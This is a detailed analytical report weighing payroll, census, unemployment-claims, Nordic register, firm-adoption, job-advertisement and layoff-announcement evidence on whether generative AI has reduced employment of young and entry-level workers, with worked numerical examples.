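In professional, information and financial services, the ACS and ADP data agree closely. The match is partly luck, given a margin of error of about 14 points, but the ACS interval clearly excludes zero. The ACS also shows that employment of young workers in this sector's most exposed occupations fell outright, by 8% in two years, compared with 6% in the ADP sample. This is the best household-survey support for the payroll findings, because the sample is representative and people use AI most in this part of the economy.

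Elsewhere the ADP gap is always more negative. ADP's mix of clients explains little of this. Professional, information and financial services, the sectors with the largest gaps, employ 34% of young workers in its sample, against 22% in the ACS. But weighting the five ADP gaps by the ACS employment shares reduces their average only from about −12.6 to −10.9 points. This rough calculation suggests that most of the discrepancy lies within sectors.

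The largest conflict is in education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows employment of young workers falling by 12% in the least exposed occupations and rising by 13% in the most exposed. The 12% fall looks doubtful because in a simple count of respondents, employment in those occupations rose by 5%. For the 2024 survey, the Census Bureau changed its estimates of immigration and other population figures, which affected the number of people each respondent represents. The change mattered most for people who are not the householder (the person who owns or rents the home), who make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed.

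The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and rates between years where possible, rather than totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed totals, so they repeated the comparison with simple counts. This widened the ACS gap from −2.2 to −4.7 points. For full-time employees, the gap widened from −1.9 to −4.2 points, which closes about a fifth of the difference from ADP. But simple counts also change when some kinds of people become less willing to answer.

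The remaining difference may come from where young people found work. If a large insurer that uses ADP stops hiring junior analysts and a new company outside the sample hires them, the payroll records show a loss, while the ACS shows no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against applying the size of their estimate to the whole economy. The ACS results justify that warning, at least up to 2024. The ACS comparison does not cover later years, and by mid-2026 the payroll gap had grown by about half.

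## What government employment records show

Government records can help test whether young people are finding AI-exposed jobs at companies outside the ADP sample, because nearly every employer has to report its workers' pay to the unemployment insurance system. Unlike ADP's balanced panel, these records include start-ups and firms that close.

### How insurance filings become job counts

Every quarter, employers tell a state agency how much they paid each worker. Federal and state laws require nearly all employers to file these reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes, while response rates to voluntary surveys have been falling. The states send the wage records to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers by Social Security number and adds details such as age, according to Beech's *What can federal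 data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Some months later, the Bureau publishes the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), tables of employment, hires, separations and earnings by age, industry and state.

The filings contain quarterly pay but no start or end dates, so the Bureau infers these from the pattern of payments. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* gives the rules:

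- A worker is employed at the start of a quarter if the employer paid her in both that quarter and the one before.
- A hire is a worker whom the employer paid this quarter but not last quarter.
- A separation is a worker whom the employer paid this quarter but not next quarter.

Suppose an insurer employs a claims assistant from May to September. She counts as a hire in the second quarter, as employed at the start of the third, and as a separation in the third. A temp who works there only in July and August counts as both a hire and a separation in the third quarter, but never appears in the employment count.

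The QWI's main weakness for studying AI is that they don't include occupation. Economists have to score a whole industry, usually by averaging the exposure of the occupations it employs, so an insurer's cleaners get the same score as its accountants. Suppose 60% of an industry's young workers have exposed jobs. If employers cut those jobs by 20% and keep the rest, the industry's employment of young workers falls by 12%. It also falls by 12% if employers cut every kind of job by 12%, which would suggest a slump in the industry rather than AI. Economists can't tell the two cases apart using the QWI.

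Industry figures can also change when work moves between firms. In the 1990s, American manufacturers contracted out so much factory work to staffing companies that it affected whether measured production jobs in manufacturing rose or fell. The QWI also leave out independent contractors. Beech notes that a growing number of states collect more details in their wage records, including job titles.

### Fewer young hires in exposed industries

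Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used these records in *You’re (not) Hired*. Tucker ranked industry-state cells by AI exposure and used an event study to compare workers aged 22 to 24 in more and less exposed cells, quarter by quarter.

In the most exposed quintile of cells, the number of young people hired fell as soon as ChatGPT came out and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, to the middle of 2025, employment of young workers in these cells fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because fewer were hired. Employment in less exposed industries was stable over the same period. Earnings of young workers also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than elsewhere.

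This is important support for the payroll findings because it comes from a different source with much broader coverage, which makes the decline among exposed young workers less likely to be peculiar to ADP's clients. But a handful of sectors dominate the most exposed quintile. Tucker found that higher exposure went with fewer young hires and lower young employment in most sectors, while the other QWI study found only weak evidence of a gap within broad sectors.

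That study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends to the end of 2025. The table shows the employment changes behind the study's triple difference, which covers 21 states and measures change from the year before ChatGPT's release. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the other figures in the table.

| | Ages 22–24 | Ages 35–44 |
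|---|---|---|
| Most exposed industries | −13% | +2% |
| Other industries | +9% | +7% |

Young workers did about as well as older workers in less exposed industries, but fell far behind them in the exposed industries, where young workers' employment declined outright.

The paper draws a less certain conclusion than Tucker does about the role of hiring. How much hiring contributed to the measured decline depends on whether hires include everyone who started during the quarter or only those still on the payroll at its end. Very short jobs like the temp's add equally to hires and separations, so their number can change without affecting employment. The QWI also can't show whether a missing hire would have been someone's first job or a move from another employer.

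### Why the hiring rate recovered but employment did not

By early 2025, the hiring rate for young workers in the most exposed cells had largely recovered. Tucker attributes this recovery to the fall in employment. The hiring rate is the number of hires divided by employment, so it can rise when employment shrinks, even if firms hire no more people than before.

In the invented example below, a group of firms employs 1,000 young workers. A fifth of them leave every quarter, and the firms hire 200 people to replace them. Starting in quarter 1, the firms hire only 176 people each quarter.

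| Quarter | Employed at start | Hires | Separations | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 176 | 200 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 976 | 176 | 195 | 18.0% |
| 5 | 929 | 176 | 186 | 18.9% |
| 11 | 893 | 176 | 179 | 19.7% |

After ten quarters, the hiring rate is almost back to 20%, but the firms still hire 12% fewer people than before and employ 11% fewer. Employment eventually settles at 880, when the 176 people hired each quarter again make up a fifth of the workforce. It would return to 1,000 only if the firms went back to hiring 200 people a quarter, and even then it would take years.

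A government that tracked only the hiring rate would therefore see a dip followed by a recovery. The number of hires is a better guide to how many openings young people have lost.

### Earlier shifts and interest rates

Tucker's results do not clearly show that AI caused the fall. When Tucker compared young workers with older workers in the same industries, some trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses two possible reasons, the growth of remote work and rising education levels among workers in exposed occupations.

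Hiring of young workers nevertheless dropped abruptly, relative to hiring of older ones, when ChatGPT came out. The drop occurred both in hiring that adds jobs and in hiring that replaces people who leave. If a firm starts a quarter with 20 young workers, hires eight and loses five, three of the hires add jobs and five replace people who left. A slow trend that began in 2020 can't easily explain a sudden drop in both.

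The speed of the drop also makes AI a less obvious explanation, since few firms could have adopted ChatGPT so soon. Some employers may have held back hiring in anticipation. But quarterly data can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effects of other events that winter, including layoffs at technology companies.

To test the effect of interest rates, Tucker first estimated how employment, hires and separations in each industry responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Economists use unexpected changes because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, and that strength would otherwise hide the damage from higher rates. On average, industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to these changes.

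The second step was to add up the effects of the surprises that actually occurred through 2023. In simplified form,

effect on employment this quarter = sum over earlier quarters of (surprise in that quarter × estimated response after that length of time).

By this calculation, monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment among young workers through mid-2025. If the same share applies to the 12% fall, monetary policy would account for up to 3 percentage points and leave at least 9 unexplained. Tucker found no evidence that monetary policy surprises could explain how quickly hiring fell at the most exposed firms.

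This is a better test than the interest-rate control in the payroll study because it covers the rate increases of 2022 and 2023. But the method measures only how firms respond to surprises. Firms also respond to rate increases they expect, so the full effect of higher rates could be larger.

### Layoffs in unemployment-insurance claims

Claims for unemployment benefits can show layoffs within weeks. In California, claimants choose their previous occupation from a list, a detail the QWI lack. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched these occupations to exposure scores and defined high exposure as a score in the top quarter, which for β means 0.49 or more.

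California unemployment claims data show no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. Monthly updates in the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) have not changed this finding. In October, the three-month average of high-exposure claims was about 49,800 a month, slightly lower than in September.

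The state total hides an increase among college graduates. Claims from people with a bachelor's degree in high-exposure occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. An event study confirmed that claims rose more among these graduates than among similarly educated workers in low-exposure occupations. Claims from workers in high-exposure occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high.

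So layoffs may be adding to the effects of weak hiring for some exposed workers, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The peak came in mid-2023, when few firms used AI and technology companies were cutting staff after their pandemic hiring. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of claimants began to rise months before ChatGPT's release, much as Frank and colleagues found for unemployment risk nationally.
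- Claims normally vary with the season, and the graduate figures are not seasonally adjusted. A comparison between November and July probably exaggerates the increase.
- The figures are numbers of claims, not rates. If more graduates now work in exposed occupations than in 2019, more of them would lose their jobs even if the risk of layoff were the same.

Hyman and colleagues think post-pandemic adjustment probably explains the first rise, but find it harder to explain why claims were still elevated in 2025 and 2026. They present the increase as an early signal, not as evidence that AI caused it.

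They also checked whether claims would reveal AI layoffs. They picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs dated between March 2024 and April 2025. Before the layoffs, these employers' workers filed about 100 claims a week in total. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among workers with high exposure, and about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. Claims can clearly reveal a large layoff at a known employer, but they might not reveal the same number of job losses spread over thousands of firms.

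### Why claims miss people who were never hired

California pays unemployment benefits only to people who lost a job through no fault of their own and earned enough beforehand. A graduate who hasn't found a job meets neither condition. In the earlier example of the junior analysts, the 180 jobs lost through reduced hiring would generate no claims.

Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase among young people in unemployment claims from jobs highly exposed to AI. This does little to contradict the payroll records, which show a fall in hiring rather than a rise in separations. Even young workers who are laid off may not have worked long enough to qualify for benefits, or may not know they can claim them.

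Many older workers don't claim unemployment benefits either. In 2022, nearly three quarters of unemployed people did not apply, according to BLS figures reported by Fortune. Some laid-off workers find another job first, and the self-employed are usually not covered. California also caps benefits at $450 a week, less than a fifth of what a programmer earning $2,400 a week was paid. Steady claims are therefore reasonable evidence against a wave of layoffs, but almost no evidence about entry-level hiring.

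### Registers in the Nordic countries

Nordic governments collect the occupation data that American wage records lack. In Norway, for example, every employer reports each worker's occupation and pay every month. Economists there can repeat the American payroll analysis for the whole workforce instead of only the employees of one payroll company's clients.

The Swedish results are the closest to the American ones. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of within-firm comparison as the first Stanford study and found that the age mix within Swedish employers shifted after generative AI arrived, but total demand for labor did not fall. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5%, while employment of the oldest workers had risen by 1.3%. The fall is less than half the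 13% the Stanford team first reported, but almost the same as the 5.3 log points the team obtained with revised data and its original rules for including firms.

The Swedish decline may also have causes other than AI. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues found that a broad decline in job advertisements fits the timing of the rate increases better than the timing of AI. Swedish law favors long-serving staff when employers cut jobs, so a general cutback can fall mainly on young workers.

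In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the main Stanford analyses with data on Finland's whole population and found no systematic displacement of young workers in jobs more exposed to AI. Youth employment fell modestly, which they attribute to demographic change.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) tracks all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. The paper finds some signs of a decline among young people in selected jobs, such as software development. But when all occupations are ranked by exposure, the relative decline among young workers in the most exposed quintile is an "imprecise zero".

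Other Norwegian studies have mixed results. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found small declines for young workers that were not statistically significant. When they repeated the calculation as if AI had arrived earlier than it did, the estimates were larger for most age groups, so at least part of the decline reflects older trends. Vatne and colleagues (2026), whose work Hernæs and Kostøl summarize, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations where people use Claude more.

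Low use of AI can't easily explain the weak Norwegian results. A Microsoft report ranks Norway third in the world for AI use, and the share of Norwegian firms using AI rose from 11% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. But Hernæs and Kostøl's youngest group covers ages 21 to 30. In the American payroll data, the gap is much smaller at 26 to 30 than at 22 to 25, so combining the two age groups would make a similar Norwegian gap harder to see.

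Danish registers show early-career declines like the American ones, although a study of AI users there did not link them to AI adoption at work. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Palladino and colleagues) reports fewer hires and terminations on permanent contracts among young people in highly exposed jobs in France. The French result resembles the American payroll pattern, but differences among the Nordic countries suggest that high AI exposure alone doesn't determine how young workers fare.

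## What comparisons of firms that adopt AI show

An occupation's AI exposure score is the same for every employer. Two insurers may employ claims assistants who do the same work, though only one has adopted AI. If AI is displacing claims assistants, job losses should be larger at that insurer. Comparing the two insurers should also give economists better evidence of cause than comparing claims assistants with cooks. Interest rates, remote work and a weak market for graduates affect claims assistants at both insurers, so subtracting the change in their employment at one insurer from the change at the other removes much of the influence of these factors.

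### How the comparison can mislead

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink on four problems with this approach. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, economists measure adoption poorly, firms may act before they adopt, and adopters' decisions affect workers and customers at other firms. The invented figures below show how each problem can change the result. Adopters and other firms both start with 100 junior jobs.

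| What happens | Adopters | Other firms | Measured gap | AI's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 10 juniors at adopters | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| AI replaces 10 juniors at adopters, which were about to add 10 anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| AI replaces 10 juniors at adopters and 5 at other firms that use it unnoticed | −10 | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| All firms hire 10 fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
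| AI replaces 10 juniors at adopters, which then win customers from other firms and hire 15 | +5 | −15 | +20 | −10 |

The measured gap equals AI's total effect only in the top row. In the bottom row, AI seems to create jobs even though the total number of jobs falls.

Measurement is a serious problem because estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) compares several. In a Census Bureau survey, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In a survey of executives in November 2025, about 78% did. Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau counts every business equally, so small firms dominate. Weighting by employment raises one of its estimates from 18% to 32%.

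### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, inferred adoption from job advertisements, much as Hampole and colleagues had inferred it from résumés. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They searched 199 million US advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", which left about 603,000.
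2. They had an AI model pick out the advertisements for "integrators", people who would build generative AI into a firm's own work. It found about 132,000.
3. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one integrator by March 2025.

Hosseini and Lichtinger identified 10,433 adopters among 281,000 firms, making up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs. To track employment, they used the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. Revelio sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority, and the economists called the lowest two "junior".

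Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Then it began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change after ChatGPT's release.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm and again found a fall of about 9%. But a general hiring freeze would also reduce junior employment more than senior employment. Comparing occupations is a more useful check, and the fall was concentrated in those more exposed to AI. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to little-exposed ones, after subtracting any such change at other firms. Senior employment showed no similar fall.

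As in the payroll records, the decline came from reduced hiring. Each quarter, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% fall in hiring, which appears to be a mistake. They divide by 5.06 hires a quarter, apparently the average for all firms, most of which are small. An average adopter makes about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the fall in junior hiring is closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the employment result much better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter over nine quarters is 26 people, or about 12% of the 226 juniors at an average adopter.

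The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, but only about one in twenty of these firms had advertised for an integrator by the end of 2022. A firm that first advertised for one in 2025 is counted as an adopter in the earlier years too. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring in advance for work they expected AI to take over.

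They also aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment did not diverge significantly in the two years before that date. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years. This is their best evidence that adoption itself matters, but it fits poorly with their explanation for the early start. If firms had cut hiring in advance, junior employment should have fallen before the first advertisement.

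The main weakness is that adopters are unusual. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services. Such firms might have cut junior hiring after 2022 for reasons other than AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger controlled for trends in each broad sector, but the information sector includes both software companies and newspapers. They also found no sign that adopters' junior employment had been especially sensitive to unexpected interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021, but rates rose much more in 2022 than in any of those years. The evidence is stronger against another explanation, the end of a pandemic hiring boom, because junior employment at adopters had not boomed relative to that at other firms.

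Other evidence on hiring by AI adopters is conflicting. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters' total job advertisements also fell relative to other firms' from early 2023, while SIEPR concludes that there is no evidence that adoption reduces firms' advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite work on Britain by Klein Teeselink and colleagues (2025) among studies that link AI adoption or exposure to lower junior employment.

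### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The respondents worked in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The economists linked the answers to government registers of monthly pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

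About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use AI chatbots, and the economists counted them as adopters. Selection seems less of a problem here than in the American study, because within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots.

They found almost no effect on pay or employment:

- Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT. Their earnings and hours have not changed relative to non-users' since, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.
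- Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces. The estimates again rule out effects above 2%.
- The share of early-career workers at these workplaces did not change either, and the estimates rule out effects of more than a third of a percentage point.

The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings and hours, according to FlowingData (2025). The current version states a wider margin but reaches the same conclusion.

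Early-career employment has nevertheless declined in several of the exposed occupations, as in the United States. Across the 11 occupations, the early-career share was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated how much of this adoption could explain. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest fall their estimates allow, the overall share would fall by

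0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points.

That is less than a quarter of the decline. The rest must have another cause or come from effects of AI on adopters and non-adopters alike.

The estimates for total hours are precise but less conclusive than they look, because workers at the other workplaces also used AI. Even where employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Daily use was 18% where employers only encouraged chatbot use and 28% where they also provided training and a company chatbot. So adoption by an employer added only 11 to 21 daily users per 100 workers. If each additional daily user reduced the employer's need for labor by a tenth of a job, total hours would fall by 1% to 2%, which this comparison could easily fail to detect.

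For workers' own earnings, Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. These groups had no detectable change in earnings either. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which may be why employers did not reduce hours. The method could detect some changes, since it showed that by December 2024 chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users.

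### Firms that spend the most on AI

Another way to measure adoption is to look at what firms pay for. Ramp processes card payments and bills for businesses, so it can see when a firm starts buying AI services and how much it spends. For their 2026 spending study, Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's records with Revelio's résumé data for 21,559 US firms. The three researchers, two of whom work at Ramp, counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and they followed employment until February 2026.

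Adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared them with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity. Relative to these firms, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee increased total employment by 10% and entry-level employment by 12% over the first two years. Adopters that spent less had no significant change in either.

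We doubt that AI caused most of this growth. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and initially spent about $34 per employee a month, or roughly $900 a month per firm. After 18 months, their estimated employment gain was 32%, or eight or nine people. So much hiring seems more likely to come from ambitious plans, which could also lead small firms to buy more AI, than from a bill of this size. When Kharazian and colleagues split the results by sector, the gain was statistically significant only in information, which includes many software firms. They also found some differences in growth before adoption between heavy spenders and the comparison group.

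Even if firms that adopt AI really do grow, their growth could come at other firms' expense. Brynjolfsson replied to the study that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" while exposed occupations shrink across the economy, according to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026).

Employment figures also leave out freelancers, whom a firm can replace without changing its payroll. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study of Ramp's records by their co-author Stevens. In that study, firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. Policy Gradients reports that more than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely by 2025, though some would have stopped without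 AI.

### What executives report

Executives may know about effects that outsiders can't see. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard describe the effects that executives perceived on employment and productivity as limited.

On average, the American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and reduce employment by 1.2% over the next three years (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Even a cut this small could affect young people considerably, depending on how firms make it. Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers, 80 of them early in their careers, cuts 12 jobs over three years. If it does this only by hiring fewer beginners, its early-career employment falls by 15%.

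In a business survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their employment over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting an increase. For 2026, the expected difference was 2 points. These figures count firms, not jobs, so a company that cut one position counts as much as one that cut a thousand. Executives answering any such survey also have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI.

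### Do the American and Danish results conflict?

The three studies reach different conclusions about junior employment.

| Study | What counts as adoption | Compared with | Data through | Junior employment at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US résumés | Advertising for an AI integrator | Firms that had not advertised for one | March 2025 | About −9% |
| Danish registers | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | Workplaces that do not encourage it | December 2024 | No detectable change |
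| US spending records | Heavy AI spending | Firms that became heavy spenders later | February 2026 | About +12% |

The American résumé study and the Danish study address partly different questions. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied American firms that recruit specialists to build AI into their operations. Humlum and Vestergaard studied ordinary Danish workplaces that encourage people to use a chatbot. Encouraging chatbot use is a much smaller step, and an employer could do it for years without redesigning any junior job.

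But the results would conflict if both kinds of adoption had the same effect. If early-career employment fell by 9% at a Danish workplace and other employment did not change, the early-career share would drop from 8% to about 7.3%. That drop is twice the largest that the Danish estimates allow. The studies' different periods can't explain the discrepancy, because the American decline had reached 9% by mid-2024. The cost of hiring and firing can't easily explain it either, because Humlum and Vestergaard describe this cost as similarly low in both countries.

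The two American studies conflict more directly. Both use Revelio's résumés and define junior jobs as the lowest two levels of seniority, yet their estimates have opposite signs. Both estimates could be correct for the firms they cover, because the integrator firms are about twenty times the size of the heavy spenders. A large company might use AI to do without some trainees, while a start-up uses it to grow. Among the lighter spenders, which average 193 employees, entry-level employment changed by an estimated −1.7% (95% interval about −5% to +2%). This doesn't support a 9% fall, but these firms spent less than $3 per employee a month on AI.

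We give the Danish study the most weight on whether adoption caused job losses, because its adopters resemble their comparison employers more closely than those in the other studies do. The study makes it unlikely that employers' encouragement of chatbot use caused much of the decline in early-career jobs up to the end of 2024. As Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, it can't rule out that both groups of employers froze hiring in anticipation of AI. They looked for wider effects by asking workers whether AI had changed their earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said it had not. But everyone they asked already worked in one of the 11 occupations, so the survey missed people whom employers had never hired.

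The Danish data end five months before the general release of Claude Code in May 2025, and the résumé data end two months before it. Neither study can show what happens when firms adopt AI agents that complete whole tasks.

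## What job advertisements, layoff notices and trend gaps can show

Studies of firms and government records lag events by months or years. By contrast, job advertisements are visible online as soon as employers place them, and a count of the layoffs announced in November 2026 came out on December 3. But an advertisement may not lead to a hire, and the reason an employer gives for a layoff may not be the real one.

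### Junior and senior job advertisements

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed researchers examined US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, which the data company Lightcast had collected from job boards and employers' websites. They treated occupations as highly exposed to AI if they scored at least 0.2 on Anthropic's usage-based exposure measure.

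They compared advertisements for these occupations with advertisements for all others. A gap opened before 2022, showed no clear further change in trend after ChatGPT's release, and stopped growing after 2023. Like the spring 2022 peak that Iscenko and Curto Millet found, the gap's early start counts against AI as the original cause. The leveling off is less informative, because a single lasting cut in hiring can keep widening the payroll gap for several years.

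The researchers also compared junior with senior advertisements within the highly exposed occupations. If employers were using AI in place of beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen relative to senior ones after 2022, but the difference between the two fluctuated without a clear trend. The researchers concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main driver.

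This is good evidence that employers have not singled out junior jobs. Young people could still have lost the most work, because an equal cut in hiring at all ages shrinks the youngest group most. The result is harder to reconcile with the ADP records, in which hiring fell below the replacement level only for exposed young workers.

Part of the conflict may come from a change in what employers mean by a junior job. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis of entry-level advertisements by the consulting firm PwC. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the newly requested skills were ones that employers traditionally expected of experienced workers, such as leadership and managing stakeholders. The share was 7% in the least exposed occupations. Openings for these redefined entry-level roles have grown by 35% since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk by 10%.

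Suppose a bank used to advertise ten junior analyst jobs and fill them with new graduates. It now advertises the same ten jobs but asks for experience with clients, and hires ten people aged 28. A count of junior advertisements would show no change, although new graduates have lost all ten openings.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US found a small decline in the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries with widespread AI use. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), while the share in the economy as a whole was almost unchanged. If the usual share were 20%, this would be a drop to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York Fed's, because an industry's entry-level share can also fall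 when it advertises fewer jobs in the occupations with the most entry-level jobs.

### Advertisements that employers may not mean to fill

Wiles and Horton (2025) raise a different problem, which is that AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Writing an advertisement used to take some time, which discouraged managers who were unsure whether they needed anyone. Now a manager can have AI draft the text and post the advertisement before deciding whether to hire.

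In an invented example, employers place 1,000 advertisements and make 1,000 hires. Then AI takes over some of the work, and they hire only 800 people. But because advertisements are now easier to write, they also place 200 speculative ones that lead to no hires. The number of advertisements stays at 1,000 while hiring falls by a fifth.

Speculative advertisements would hide displacement most effectively in office occupations, where managers are most likely to have access to AI. They would distort the comparison of junior with senior jobs only if they were more common at one level than the other. They also can't explain why advertisements for occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT existed.

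Even advertisements for real vacancies are an imprecise guide to hiring. A bank may recruit fifty graduates through one advertisement, or recruit them through a university without advertising. Advertisements can therefore give an early hint that demand for workers is changing, but confirming it requires hiring records from payroll companies or governments.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

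Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly report on the number of job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, as Blumenfeld reported in *Challenger Report* (2026). They announced 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. They attributed 142,393 to AI from January to November, 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster, from about 5% to 21%, because total cuts fell. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%.

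The monthly figures are very erratic. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Subtracting cumulative totals gives the figures for the later months.

| Months of 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI, per month |
|---|---|
| January–July | 16,100 |
| August–October | 2,900 |
| November | 21,000 |

The count fell by four fifths in late summer and then rose sevenfold in November, probably because of a few large announcements. AI's effect on employment can hardly have changed that much in so short a time. In November, Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%. The plan probably accounts for much of the increase in announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. It runs until 2030, which means many of the jobs in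 November's count still exist.

The count covers only a small part of all layoffs. Employers in California announced 137,050 cuts from January to November. Californians in highly exposed occupations alone file about that many unemployment claims in three months.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Others may cite AI because they are cutting staff to pay for it, rather than because it has taken over the work. Human Resources Director suggests that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks much like ordinary cost cutting. A government could apply this test to individual announcements.

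Employers also have reasons not to blame AI for layoffs. Doing so may anger customers and politicians, and it may alarm the remaining staff, whose help the company needs to introduce the technology. Some employers may not know whether AI was the cause. If a firm adopts AI, loses a large client and reorganizes a department in the same quarter, no single cause accounts for the layoffs.

US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days. Since March 2025, New York State's notice form has also included a question about whether technology such as AI is a reason for the layoffs. An employer has little to gain by answering yes to a labor department, so the answers could understate AI's role even if the same company overstates it to investors. Neither notices nor announcements include jobs that employers never fill. In a New York Fed survey of businesses in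 its region, quoted in beSpacific's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?*, very few firms reported layoffs because of AI, but some had scaled back hiring.

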